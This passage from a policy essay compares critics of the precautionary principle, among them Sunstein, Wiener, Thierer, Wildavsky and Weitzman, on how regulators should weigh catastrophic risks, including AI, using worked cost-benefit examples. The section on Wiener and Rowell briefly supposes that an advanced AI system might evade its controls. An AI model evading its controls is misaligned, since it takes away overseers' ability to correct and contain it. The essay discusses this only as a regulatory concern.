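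The inability to learn from an event also does not show how much a government should spend to prevent it. An extremely improbable event might be impossible to learn from and still not deserve an expensive precaution. With the word "judicious," Wiener leaves that decision to be made by weighing costs and risks.

### Why experts may worry more than the public

Critics of the precautionary principle often suspect that public fear drives excessive regulation. Wiener thinks this is roughly right for unusual but memorable dangers. After a terrorist attack or a nuclear accident, the public tends to worry more than experts do. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a presentation to the OECD, suggests that the public tends to worry less than experts about the rarest catastrophes. Experts can calculate or model the danger of an asteroid strike, but most people have no memory of such an event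 to alarm them. He calls this the unavailability heuristic.

A second reason is "mass numbing," a term he takes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. A single identified victim can move people more than a million anonymous ones. If people valued each life equally, their concern would rise in proportion to the number of deaths, and under Sunstein's premium for mass death it would rise faster. Slovic found that concern often rises more slowly than the number of deaths and may even fall when that number becomes very large.

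The threat of punishment also works badly against such catastrophes, a problem Wiener calls underdeterrence. A bank that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to avoid a financial collapse, and a disaster that destroyed the courts would leave nobody to punish those responsible.

Wiener's curves comparing public and expert concern are sketches, not survey results. His 2005 review mentions research, some of it by Slovic, in which people exaggerated rare dangers they dreaded. A rare catastrophe that people can vividly imagine might therefore alarm the public as much as it alarms experts. Experts can also be wrong as a group, as Graham's example of the Malthusian forecasts shows. Expert concern is a reason to examine a danger closely, but it doesn't replace an estimate of how likely the danger is.

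Wiener proposes that a central oversight office push agencies to act. Graham's office had already begun sending agencies "prompt letters," which urged them to consider new regulations that appeared to be worth their cost. Wiener would use such prompts to start both research and policy on rare catastrophes, which agencies might otherwise ignore because no voter is asking about them.

### Catastrophic side effects

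Even under his exception for catastrophe, Wiener insists that regulators assess "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs" before they act, because a measure against one catastrophe might cause another. In the 2005 review, he imagines that a tax on greenhouse gases might lead to the use of nuclear fusion, which could have some tiny risk of its own, or that a mission to deflect an asteroid might bring an alien pathogen back to Earth.

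These examples are far-fetched, but Wiener's recent work deals with a more realistic one. Solar radiation modification would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might prevent the worst effects of climate change, but Abatayo and colleagues (2020), whom Wiener cites, warn that it might cool the planet too much. Wiener and several co-authors have published a series of papers on how to compare the risks of using the technology with those of not using it.

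A side effect can change which of two precautions is better. Suppose that humanity faces a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction, the target risk. One measure would halve that risk but create a new one-in-50,000 chance of extinction. It would reduce the total risk by three in 100,000, preventing 240,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. A milder measure that cut the target risk by four in 100,000 without creating a new one would prevent 320,000. A regulator who looked only at the target risk would choose the first measure, even though the second would prevent more expected deaths.

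In practice, the odds of both the target risk and the side effect may be unknown. Wiener then has no numbers to compare, and the inability to learn from experience applies equally to a catastrophe that the precaution might cause. His best advice is to look for a risk-superior measure, which avoids the trade-off, but he cannot promise that one exists.

### What they say about artificial intelligence

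In his speeches from 2002 to 2004, Graham lists computers and the Internet among the inventions that a demand for proof of safety might have blocked. He counts the lost benefits of a new technology against restricting it, and the same reasoning would apply to AI.

Wiener has written directly about the existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (Wiener and Rowell, 2025), written with Arden Rowell, a fellow law professor, draws on the history of climate policy. Wiener's February 2026 curriculum vitae also lists a 2024 conference talk on the subject (Wiener, 2026). He has belonged to a forum on international cooperation on AI since 2020 and joined the advisory board of a RAND center on catastrophic risk in 2025.

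George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center published Wiener and Rowell's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* in September 2026. They argue that new technologies tend to share four features that matter to regulators: little is known about them at first, they keep changing, they may have extreme risks or benefits, and they or their operators may react to regulation.

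Graham and Wiener recommend adaptive regulation as the default, so that governments can revise their rules as they learn. They want regulators to treat extreme outcomes separately, by first specifying them and then preparing for them, for example by working through detailed scenarios. This fits Wiener's earlier view that adaptive learning is dangerous when the first mistake could end civilization. But planning for a scenario is much milder than stopping or restricting a technology, and it helps only if somebody acts on the plan.

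The point that a source of risk may react to precautions is new in Wiener's account of catastrophe. An asteroid does not respond to attempts to deflect it, whereas an AI company might move its work abroad or find a way around a rule, and an advanced AI system might evade its controls. Wiener and Rowell therefore advise governments to combine mitigation, which prevents harm, with adaptation, by which they mean coping or coexistence. Adaptation is useful against harms that people survive, but prevention has to work the first time against the existential risks in Wiener's 2020 essay.

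## Wildavsky, Goklany and Thierer on limits to trial and error

Wiener makes his exception for catastrophes that people cannot learn from. Three other critics, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the policy analysts Indur Goklany and Adam Thierer, think that new technology usually makes people safer and that governments should allow it unless there is a strong reason not to. They therefore have to explain when a society should not rely on trial and error.

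### Wildavsky on learning from mistakes

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argues that taking risks makes life safer over time, because people try new things and correct the mistakes when some of the trials go wrong. He contrasts this with "trial without error," in which nobody may try anything until they know it will do no harm.

Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, quotes Wildavsky's objection to that demand. Since nobody can know in advance how a trial will turn out, a strict version would forbid every trial. A milder version, which only makes new things more expensive to try, still does harm because it leaves old hazards in place. If a regulator delays a safer kind of heater, for example, the old heaters keep poisoning people.

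Wildavsky also held that wealthier societies are healthier. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute summary of his ideas, this suggested to him that any safety regulation must at least save more people than it kills.

Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, from resilience, which is the ability to cope with a harm and recover. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually better. Money spent on preventing one predicted disaster is wasted if a different one happens, whereas wealth and knowledge help against almost any disaster.

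In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky recommends anticipation mainly for dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent. Where they can do neither, he recommends resilience. His advice would therefore usually favor resilience against a catastrophe with unknown odds, whereas Sunstein turns to maximin in that situation. Resilience works only if enough people survive to recover.

Wildavsky had addressed that problem ten years earlier in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner 1978). He and Weiner observe that most decisions react to things that have already happened. They then imagine a society whose institutions are so distrusted, or whose surroundings seem so precarious, that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. Such a society, they write, would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover."

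This is a fairly broad exception for catastrophe. It depends on whether recovery is possible and sets no minimum probability. But Wildavsky and Weiner describe a society that has lost confidence in itself, and the danger may be partly a matter of perception. They don't say how a government should determine whether a society is actually fragile or just frightened.

Wildavsky was reluctant to find such fragility in practice. On April 1, 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* defending his thesis that "no risk is the highest risk of all." In the letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), he argues that the accident showed only that risk is a part of life. Three Mile Island suits his theory well because engineers survived the mistake and could study it, but for the same reason it is poor evidence about mistakes that leave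 nobody to study them.

### Goklany's ranking of threats

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2001), Goklany is less hostile to the principle than the other writers in this group. He accepts that governments should take precautions but, like Sunstein, objects that activists overlook the dangers of doing without a technology. He therefore proposes criteria for deciding which threats should take priority.

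Goklany applies his criteria to disputes over the insecticide DDT, genetically modified crops and global warming. The table shows how they apply to DDT in a poor country with widespread malaria, where health workers would spray it on the inside walls of houses.

| Criterion | Which threat comes first | DDT in a malarial country |
|---|---|---|
| Human mortality | A threat of death to people, over a similar threat to other species | Malaria kills people, while DDT is mainly a danger to birds |
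| Human health | Usually a nonfatal threat to people, over a threat to the environment | Malaria also makes many people seriously ill |
| Immediacy | The earlier threat, other things being equal | Malaria is killing people now |
| Certainty | The more certain threat, if the consequences are equivalent | Malaria deaths are well documented, and the evidence that DDT harms people is weaker |
| Expected value | The larger expected harm, if the threats are equally certain | Malaria was killing about a million people a year worldwide |
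| Adaptation | The threat that people are less able to cope with | Other insecticides and drugs exist, but many cost more |
| Irreversibility | The permanent or more persistent threat | Deaths are permanent, while several bird populations recovered after DDT bans |

Nearly every consideration favors spraying, and Goklany concludes that a worldwide ban would be the less cautious policy. In a rich country that has eliminated malaria, a ban would cause few or no deaths, so the danger to birds could justify it. The same principle can therefore support opposite policies in different places.

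The DDT case is easy because Goklany's criteria agree. They conflict over a remote danger of human extinction. Extinction ranks first for mortality and irreversibility, and nobody could adapt to it, but it ranks below malaria for immediacy and certainty. Goklany gives the criteria no weights, and several of them apply only when the threats are otherwise alike. His expected-value criterion compares threats that are equally certain, so it doesn't settle the hard cases, in which one threat is much larger and the other much more likely.

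Goklany favors acting on immediate threats first because people who avoid death today may live to benefit from new treatments, as many American AIDS patients did in the late 1990s. This is a good reason to treat a sick person first, but it justifies waiting to act on a distant catastrophe only if researchers are likely to find a remedy in time.

Goklany thus ranks catastrophes against other threats, such as hunger and disease, instead of making a separate exception for catastrophe. A catastrophe can rank first, but it doesn't do so automatically. For global warming, this approach led him to put the hunger and disease that poor countries already suffered ahead of steep cuts in emissions.

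### Thierer's exception

Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation* at the Mercatus Center and later moved to the R Street Institute, draws heavily on Wildavsky. His default is "innovation allowed," meaning that inventors don't need official approval in advance and governments deal with problems if they appear. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he compares this default to a green light and the precautionary principle to a red one, with many hybrids in between.

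In the first edition of the book, Thierer supported restricting an invention only if someone made "a compelling case" that it "will bring serious harm to society." He also required clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothetical, harm." Taken literally, this second requirement would exclude every catastrophe that has not yet happened. Later that year, in the Robohub essay *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), he instead asked for a thorough benefit-cost analysis showing a clear need for immediate restraints.

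Thierer (2016) added a section to the second edition of *Permissionless Innovation* because readers kept asking him when precaution does make sense. He writes there that "the threat of tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm" could require "at least a light version" of the precautionary principle. A table beneath this sentence adds a fifth feature, "highly probable," and lists the opposite kinds of harm, which generally do not justify precaution: those that are improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial.

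Thierer suggests that "anti-catastrophe principle" might be a better name for precaution in such cases, and cites the source of the name, Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*. But Sunstein reserved his principle for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, so it does not apply when a regulator can show that a harm is highly probable. If Thierer's fifth feature is a requirement, the two principles cover almost entirely different dangers.

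Once a case passes the test, Thierer still wants regulators to weigh costs and benefits, ask whether a rule could be enforced, and consider alternatives such as education. He expects that doing nothing will often be best.

### All of the conditions or any of them

A harm has to be very unusual to have all five features, while almost any accident has at least one. Thierer's wording varies on this point:

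- In *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), Thierer joins all five with "and." He says that outright bans are justified when a risk "can be shown" to be highly probable, "tangible, immediate, irreversible, and potentially catastrophic." He finds permit systems, such as those for aircraft and medicines, somewhat easier to justify because they leave room for innovation.
- In *Existential Risk & Emerging Technology Governance* (2020), he uses a shorter list. Binding law will still be needed, he writes, where the "scope, severity, and probability of severe risk are present."
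- In a 2022 blog post, *The Precautionary Principle: A Plea for Proportionality*, he returns to the four features of 2016, joined by "and," and leaves out probability. He adds that the vast majority of cases fail the test.
- In an undated summary of a draft chapter, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, he lists all five but joins them with "or," and adds harms "directly threatening to life and limb."

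The table compares these versions with the two in the 2016 book and a later one about weapons in Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023).

| Version | Features | Joined by | High probability required? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer, 2016, main sentence | Tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | Commas only | Not mentioned | At least light precaution |
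| Thierer, 2016, table | The same four, plus highly probable | A list | Apparently | Precaution "might make sense" |
| *How Much Precaution Is Wise* | All five | "And" | Yes | Outright bans |
| *A Plea for Proportionality* | The original four | "And" | Not mentioned | At least light precaution |
| Draft chapter summary | All five, plus a threat to life and limb | "Or" | Only as an alternative | Precautionary restraints |
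| Thierer, 2023, on weapons | Tangible, irreversible, catastrophic | "And" | Not mentioned | Some precautionary regulation |

The best reading is that a harm must have all four original features. In 2016 Thierer applies all four adjectives to a single harm and refers to scenarios that "meet those criteria." His remark that few cases qualify also makes sense only on this reading, because an ordinary car crash is tangible and immediate and would otherwise qualify. The "or" in the chapter summary probably means that the case for precaution grows stronger as more features are present, since he says there that restraints are "most justifiable" in such cases. A later sentence in the 2016 book also uses "or," but it describes the outcomes that should worry policymakers, not the test itself.

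The texts are less clear on whether the harm must also be highly probable. Requiring high probability for a ban but not for milder measures would reconcile most of them, but not the 2016 table, which lists high probability as a feature of harms that might justify any precaution at all. This fifth condition would exclude even the two-kilometer asteroid for which Posner wanted NASA to prepare. An unlikely catastrophe could qualify if the condition were dropped, but only if it were also immediate.

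Thierer applies his test loosely in his own examples. He says governments are right to restrict uranium and bazookas. One bazooka, however, cannot cause a catastrophe for society. He finds prudence easier to defend for human cloning and genetic experiments because they might alter human nature, a reason not on his list. In the 2023 study, he accepts that precaution may be needed for pervasive police use of facial recognition, which seriously threatens liberty but is neither clearly irreversible nor catastrophic in his sense. Other writers have simplified the test further. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* reduces it to a "concrete, near-term threat," with no mention of catastrophe.

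### His application to artificial intelligence

Thierer argues that AI innovation should be allowed by default, and in *How Much Precaution Is Wise* he calls it imprudent to ban all new AI technologies because of a possible "Terminator scenario." In 2023 he accepted that autonomous weapons might need some precautionary regulation. He considered superintelligence a much more open-ended problem, and he thought bans or pauses on AI development would be futile. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (September 2026), he and Nicholas Thielman opposed a bill in Congress to ban artificial superintelligence.

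### When the first error is final

Thierer illustrates the value of failure with the story of Thomas Edison, who said that each of his 10,000 failed light bulbs had taught him a way that would not work. Edison lost a bulb and some time with each failure. But Thierer also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that "[o]ur approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." Wiener's argument about the inability to learn leads to the same conclusion.

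Suppose each trial of a technology has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying civilization. Society has about a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 trials, but after 693 it is more likely than not to have been destroyed. Edison's odds improved as he ruled out bad designs, whereas the survivors of each of these trials learn only that nothing went wrong, which tells them little about how to make the next one safer.

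*Risky Business*, an essay from the London School of Economics, makes the argument in terms of ruin, from which a system cannot recover. According to the essay, the precautionary principle does not advise against crossing a road, because being run over is very bad but not a catastrophe. Death is still irreversible for the person who dies. The children killed by airbags could not recover, but other people survived and redesigned the airbags. The reply to Wildavsky is therefore strongest when an error would kill or disable everyone who could learn from it.

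Defenders of trial and error can point to a good record. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* accepts that past technology has done far more good than harm, but warns that the most important risks may not have appeared yet. Graham's list of successful inventions does not rule out such risks either.

Wildavsky's best answer is to make trials small so that the errors are small too, as in the gradual licensing of drugs that Wiener favors. This works when the harm grows with the size of the trial, but not for an engineered virus that spreads from a single leak. Small trials may also mislead people about a technology that is harmless on a small scale and dangerous on a large one. Wildavsky and Weiner had already conceded the point in 1978 for errors beyond recovery. Goklany's ranking gives some weight to permanence but offers no direct answer.

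In response to Bostrom, Thierer grants that some risks may be too catastrophic for permissionless innovation, but denies that the precautionary principle must then be the default. He cites Bostrom's observation that stopping technological development would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. But this objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's proposal, which is only for "limited curtailments" that would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

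Thierer's more serious answer is that controls on AI would not work. The world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, but he doubts how much treaties contributed, since the weapons are expensive and difficult to make. He argues that computer code is easy to copy, that AI has countless peaceful uses, and that rival countries would not agree to stop developing it. He prefers constant communication between governments and developers, along with informal rules and professional norms.

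These are good reasons to doubt that a global ban would succeed. They are relevant to which precaution to choose, but not to whether the danger deserves one, because the difficulty of enforcing a ban does not make an irreversible error any easier to undo. Some controls may also be more practical than he suggests, because the most powerful AI systems require enormous computing facilities, which are harder to hide than code.

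Thierer also relies on innovators to correct their mistakes, and they have the strongest reason to do so when they suffer the losses themselves. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, name him as a leading advocate of leaving AI to the market. They object that competition pushes companies to move quickly and invest too little in safety, and that markets deal badly with harms to outsiders. A company that took a small chance of ending civilization would keep the profits if all went well but share the loss with everyone else if it did not.

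## How probable and how well understood the danger must be

Under Thierer's strictest test, a catastrophe must be highly probable before governments may act. Sunstein recommends maximin only when nobody can say how probable the catastrophe is. No danger can meet both conditions. Among the other critics, some set no minimum probability, some require a credible threat, and some want evidence that the harm is likely or has already happened.

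### One hazard, described three ways

Suppose a company wants to release an engineered microbe that breaks down plastic in the ocean. In the worst case, the microbe would spread and kill everyone on Earth within a year. Governments could make the company use sealed tanks on land instead. That would eliminate the danger but cost $480 billion, including the value of the cleaner ocean that people would give up. At $6 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $48,000 trillion.

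This harm is severe, permanent and immediate enough to meet every critic's exception, so their verdicts depend on what scientists can say about its probability. Scientists might put the probability at one in a million or between 1 and 10 percent, or they might be unable to estimate it. The table shows whether each critic would require the tanks in each case, assuming they all value a life at $6 million.

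| Critic | One in a million | Between 1% and 10% | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein | Only with a premium of ten times the expected loss | Yes | Probably, under maximin |
| Posner | No | Yes | Only with evidence that the chance exceeds one in 100,000 |
| Graham | No, the cost is out of proportion | Yes, if the evidence is plausible | Perhaps, but research may come first |
| Wiener | Depends on the size of his premium | Yes | Favors early action, but gives no rule for how much |
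| Thierer, if harm must be "highly probable" | No | No | No |
| Thierer, without that condition | Possibly, after weighing the costs | Probably | Possibly, after weighing the costs |

If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the expected loss is $48 billion, a tenth of what the tanks cost. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is $480 trillion, 1,000 times the cost, so anyone who works with expected values would require the tanks. Thierer's strictest version still would not require them, because it applies only when the danger is highly probable, and few people would describe even a 10 percent chance that way.

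When scientists cannot estimate the probability, Sunstein becomes more cautious than he was at one in a million, because maximin now applies and the tanks would cost only about 0.4 percent of a year's world output. Goklany becomes less cautious, because he ranks an uncertain threat below a certain one with equivalent consequences. Wildavsky's preference for resilience also implies less caution, although he made an exception for errors beyond recovery. Wiener's exception does not change, because it depends on whether people could learn from the disaster.

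Sunstein would do more about a danger he knows less about, which makes sense because without an estimate, the danger could be much greater than one in a million. Suppose scientists' best estimate is one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that they have overlooked a way for the microbe to spread that would raise the danger to 1 percent. The overall probability is then about one in 10,000, which is 100 times the best estimate, and the tanks are easily worth their cost.

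A critic who insists on demonstrated harm treats missing evidence as evidence of safety. Requiring demonstrated harm also gives companies a reason not to look for problems. In *Uncertainty* (2012), the law professor Daniel Farber cites David Dana's argument that the precautionary principle may correct this incentive.

### The breakeven probability

The verdicts based on expected value all come from one formula. If a precaution costs *C* and fully prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise happen with probability *p*, its expected benefit is *p* × *L*. The precaution breaks even when *p* × *L* = *C*, so the breakeven probability is *C*/*L*. For the tanks, the breakeven probability is $480 billion divided by $48,000 trillion, or one in 100,000. If the tanks removed only half the danger, that probability would be twice as high.

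Because *L* is in the denominator, the threshold falls as the disaster gets worse. In the table, the cost stays at $480 billion and only the number of deaths changes.

| Deaths | Loss | Breakeven probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | $480 billion | 100% |
| 8 million | $48 trillion | 1% |
| 200 million | $1,200 trillion | 1 in 2,500 |
| 8 billion | $48,000 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

A fixed floor doesn't adjust in this way. Suppose regulators ignored every danger with a probability below 1 percent. That floor matches the breakeven probability for a disaster that would kill 8 million people, but it is 1,000 times too high for human extinction. Regulators would ignore a 0.9 percent chance that the microbe would kill everyone, although the expected loss would be $432 trillion, more than three years of world output.

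The problem with the formula is that its threshold has no lower limit. The economist William Nordhaus illustrates this in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) with an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. In a model of welfare that economists often use, losing all consumption is infinitely bad, so society should pay the $10 trillion even if the chance of a collision were one in 100 billion billion. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic because people tolerate tiny chances of catastrophe when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

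### Manson's objection

Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson, writing in 2002, found the same three parts in every version of the principle. A damage condition describes the harm, a knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy specifies the response. In the version Manson calls the catastrophe principle, the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is met if the link is merely possible.

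Manson compares this to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because they might gain eternal happiness and would give up little. Critics reply that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Precautions have the same problem, because any precaution might also lead to a catastrophe. In Manson's example, cutting greenhouse gas emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarist governments to power and end in nuclear war. Likewise, the sealed tanks might conceivably breed a deadlier microbe. If mere possibility is enough, the catastrophe principle forbids both releasing the microbe and using the tanks.

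Most of the critics' exceptions survive this objection because they require some evidence or at least a rough probability. Sunstein's maximin rule is the most vulnerable to it. A regulator who knew nothing about the odds would have no basis for saying that the microbe was more dangerous in the ocean than in the tanks.

The problem gets worse if a catastrophe counts as an infinite loss. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017), Matthew Rendall borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which someone ignores Pascal's advice and goes out for a hamburger. That person might still end up believing in God, and any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so going for the hamburger is as good a bet as going to church. For a similar reason, if extinction were infinitely bad, releasing the microbe and using the tanks would be equally bad.

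Rendall answers that extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so the probabilities still matter. If releasing the microbe had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone and the tanks had a one-in-a-billion chance, the tanks would be safer.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme warming

Economists have had much the same argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman explains why an analyst should expect the fat tails behind his dismal theorem. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, scientists must estimate its width from limited observations, and allowing for the chance that the true curve is wider than the estimate makes the tails fatter. More data would help, but data on extreme events is scarce because they are rare. Under Weitzman's assumptions about welfare, the harm also grows faster than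 its probability falls, so the expected loss is infinite.

Weitzman averaged the results of 22 studies and added a rough allowance for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would bring a 5 percent chance of more than 10 degrees Celsius of eventual warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" but argued that, other things being equal, "the more speculative and fuzzy" the probabilities of extreme events are, the more those events should weigh in the decision.

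Nordhaus objects to how Weitzman combined the studies. In Nordhaus's example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Averaging their upper limits gives both studies equal weight and produces a result about 18 times too high. He also argues from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide would not warm the planet by more than about 12 degrees, which would rule out an infinite loss.

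The criticism of the averaging is sound, but the 12-degree limit is less reassuring because, as Weitzman had already argued, nobody knows how much damage such extreme warming would do.

Nordhaus also looked at how badly economies have collapsed. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output fell by more than half in about 1 percent of the cases he counted. Severe collapses were common enough to worry about, but the expected loss would be infinite only if people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman assumed. The weakness of this evidence is that it includes nothing like a collapse of every country at once, and a single country in collapse can still trade with its neighbors and receive aid from them.

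Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less than their argument suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus accepted that extreme events are sometimes "of extreme importance," and listed asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify careful attention. Weitzman also included "runaway computer systems" in his list of potential disasters.

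In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree mainly over which possibilities to count. Both accept that a collapse of civilization is very unlikely and that nobody knows how unlikely. In 2007 Nordhaus took this as a reason to leave collapse out of his calculations, while Weitzman took it as a reason to include it.

Rendall supports Weitzman's side by adding numbers to one of Weitzman's examples. One adviser tells a homeowner that the chance of the house burning down is one in 10,000 a year, and another says it is one in 1,000. Insurance costs $200 a year and would pay $500,000. The homeowner is 60 percent confident that the first adviser is right, and on that adviser's estimate the insurance is worth only $50 a year. But weighting both estimates by the homeowner's confidence in them makes it worth $230, so the homeowner should buy it. Acting only on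 the more believable estimate would be a mistake here, because the other one implies a much larger expected loss.

### Requiring a plausible mechanism

One way to avoid guarding against every imaginable disaster is to require some evidence that the danger is real. UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science requires the harm to be "scientifically plausible," in the definition that New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* reproduces. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic has the same purpose.

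This is a good reply to Manson. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and they have good reason to think that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. The path from emission cuts to nuclear war depends on a series of political events that nobody has much reason to expect. As Rendall points out, most actions that could conceivably end in disaster are no more likely to do so than their alternatives. The evidence therefore has to give some reason to think that an activity is more dangerous than the precaution, not just that it could cause a catastrophe.

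Weitzman reasons this way in explaining why he worries less about genetically modified crops than about the climate. He argues that natural selection has already tested countless mutations over millions of years, so an artificial gene is unlikely to take over in the wild. Nothing comparable limits the effects of adding so much carbon dioxide to the atmosphere so quickly.

It is hard to decide how much evidence to require. Turner and Hartzell warn that if the knowledge condition is too strict, the principle no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people need it. If governments required proof that the microbe could survive in seawater and infect people, they might get that proof only after the microbe was released. It would be more sensible to require only a laboratory result showing that a related microbe could do both.

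Regulators also can't use a plausibility requirement to decide how much to spend, because the microbe might have a well-understood way of killing everyone and still have only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Regulators could instead treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. This would exclude Nordhaus's asteroid and let people keep accepting trivial risks for ordinary benefits. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves results showing how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any such trade-offs.

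Weitzman understandably considers cut-offs arbitrary. A danger of one in a million a year is about one in 10,000 a century, so it can fall on either side of a cut-off depending on the period the regulator chooses. Small dangers also add up. If 1,000 companies each released a microbe with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each release would fall below a cut-off of one in a million, but together they would create a danger of about one in 1,100.

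Cut-offs can also exclude dangers that clearly deserve attention. Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Rendall thinks it was reasonable to consider this even if the chance was only about three in a million. With today's population and a value of $6 million per life, the expected loss from such a chance would be $144 billion.

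Nordhaus describes a test of whether a cut-off does harm. Suppose a building code ignores earthquakes with less than a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, and as a result requires houses to stand at least 100 meters from a fault. Analysts can repeat the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. The original cut-off was harmless if the distance hardly changes, but it is determining the policy if the distance keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000. For extinction, lowering the cut-off can easily change the decision, so a cut-off fails the test in the cases where regulators would most like to use one.

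Ignoring a danger because nobody can quantify it is even harder to defend. Doing so treats the unknown probability as zero, which is usually a poor estimate. Farber cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which left terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities out of its environmental impact statements because nobody could quantify the risk.

Farber would instead have regulators consider only the best and worst cases plausible enough to deserve attention, and weight the worst case according to how pessimistic they want to be. For climate change, he supposes a worst case that costs $1,000 trillion and a best case with a $1 trillion benefit. Even if the worst case gets a weight of only 1 percent, doing nothing has a net cost of about $9 trillion. He is less strict about nanotechnology, where the possible benefits are also very large, and recommends safety research and limits on public exposure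 but not a halt to development.

For the microbe, Farber's method would justify the tanks if regulators gave the worst case a weight of more than one in 100,000, which is also the breakeven probability. The weight replaces the missing probability, but officials choose it according to their own caution. This makes the judgment easier to see, though it gives them no way to check whether the weight is right.

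### Limiting the value of the loss

The remaining reply is to put a finite value on the worst case. Weitzman himself does this with a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for all of civilization. A figure of 100 means people would give up about 1 percent of their consumption to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of the catastrophe. He thinks 100 is roughly right for an individual's own death and that the figure for civilization is probably much higher.

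Using a figure of 1,000, Weitzman calculates that society would pay about 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that would end all life. The table extends his calculation to other figures and to a much smaller probability.

| Value placed on avoiding the catastrophe | Payment to remove a 0.5% chance | Payment to remove a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
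| 10 | 5% of consumption | 0.001% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

Any finite figure answers the objection that a tiny probability could justify almost anything. At one in 100 billion billion, even the highest value in the table would justify almost no spending. But at a 0.5 percent chance, raising the value from 10 to 1,000 raises the justified spending from a small share of consumption to most of it. Weitzman accepts this and says removing the infinity leaves "uncomfortably big numbers" that depend on limits nobody really understands.

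Dethier points out that the value of a precaution also depends on what else might go wrong. If civilization faces no other danger, removing a 1 percent chance of collapse raises its chance of survival by one percentage point. If other dangers have a 90 percent chance of destroying it, the same precaution raises its chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points. An analyst who takes every open-ended danger seriously may therefore find that preventing any single one is worth less.

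### What evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Experiments could show whether the microbe survives in seawater, and a reassuring result might change the probability of catastrophe from unknown to one in a million. Climate scientists have made similar progress. The studies that Weitzman averaged gave about a 5 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 7 degrees of warming, before he added the effect of thawing soils. According to Dethier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the top of its "very likely" range at 5 degrees in 2021, though it had less confidence in that limit than in the lower one.

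Research can also show whether a precaution would work and whether society would get a warning in time to act. Nordhaus favors basing policy on the best current estimates and revising it when surprises occur. This approach is reasonable for a danger that develops slowly and gives clear signals, but not for this microbe.

Experiments cannot settle how a government should act on the uncertainty that remains. Two officials could agree that the microbe has a plausible way of killing everyone and that nobody can estimate the odds. One might leave the danger out of the calculation because any number would be a guess, while the other might include it because leaving it out amounts to guessing zero. They could also agree on a probability of 0.5 percent and still disagree about how much of its consumption society should give up to survive.

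Dethier suggests comparing the policies each approach recommends, since people who disagree about method may still agree about what to do. Whether they agree often depends on the price of the precaution. If a $480 million filter worked as well as the tanks, its breakeven probability would be one in 100 million. Sunstein, Posner and Graham could all support it even at a probability of one in a million, and the main opposition would come from critics who require the harm to be likely or demonstrated.

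## How severe and how permanent the harm must be

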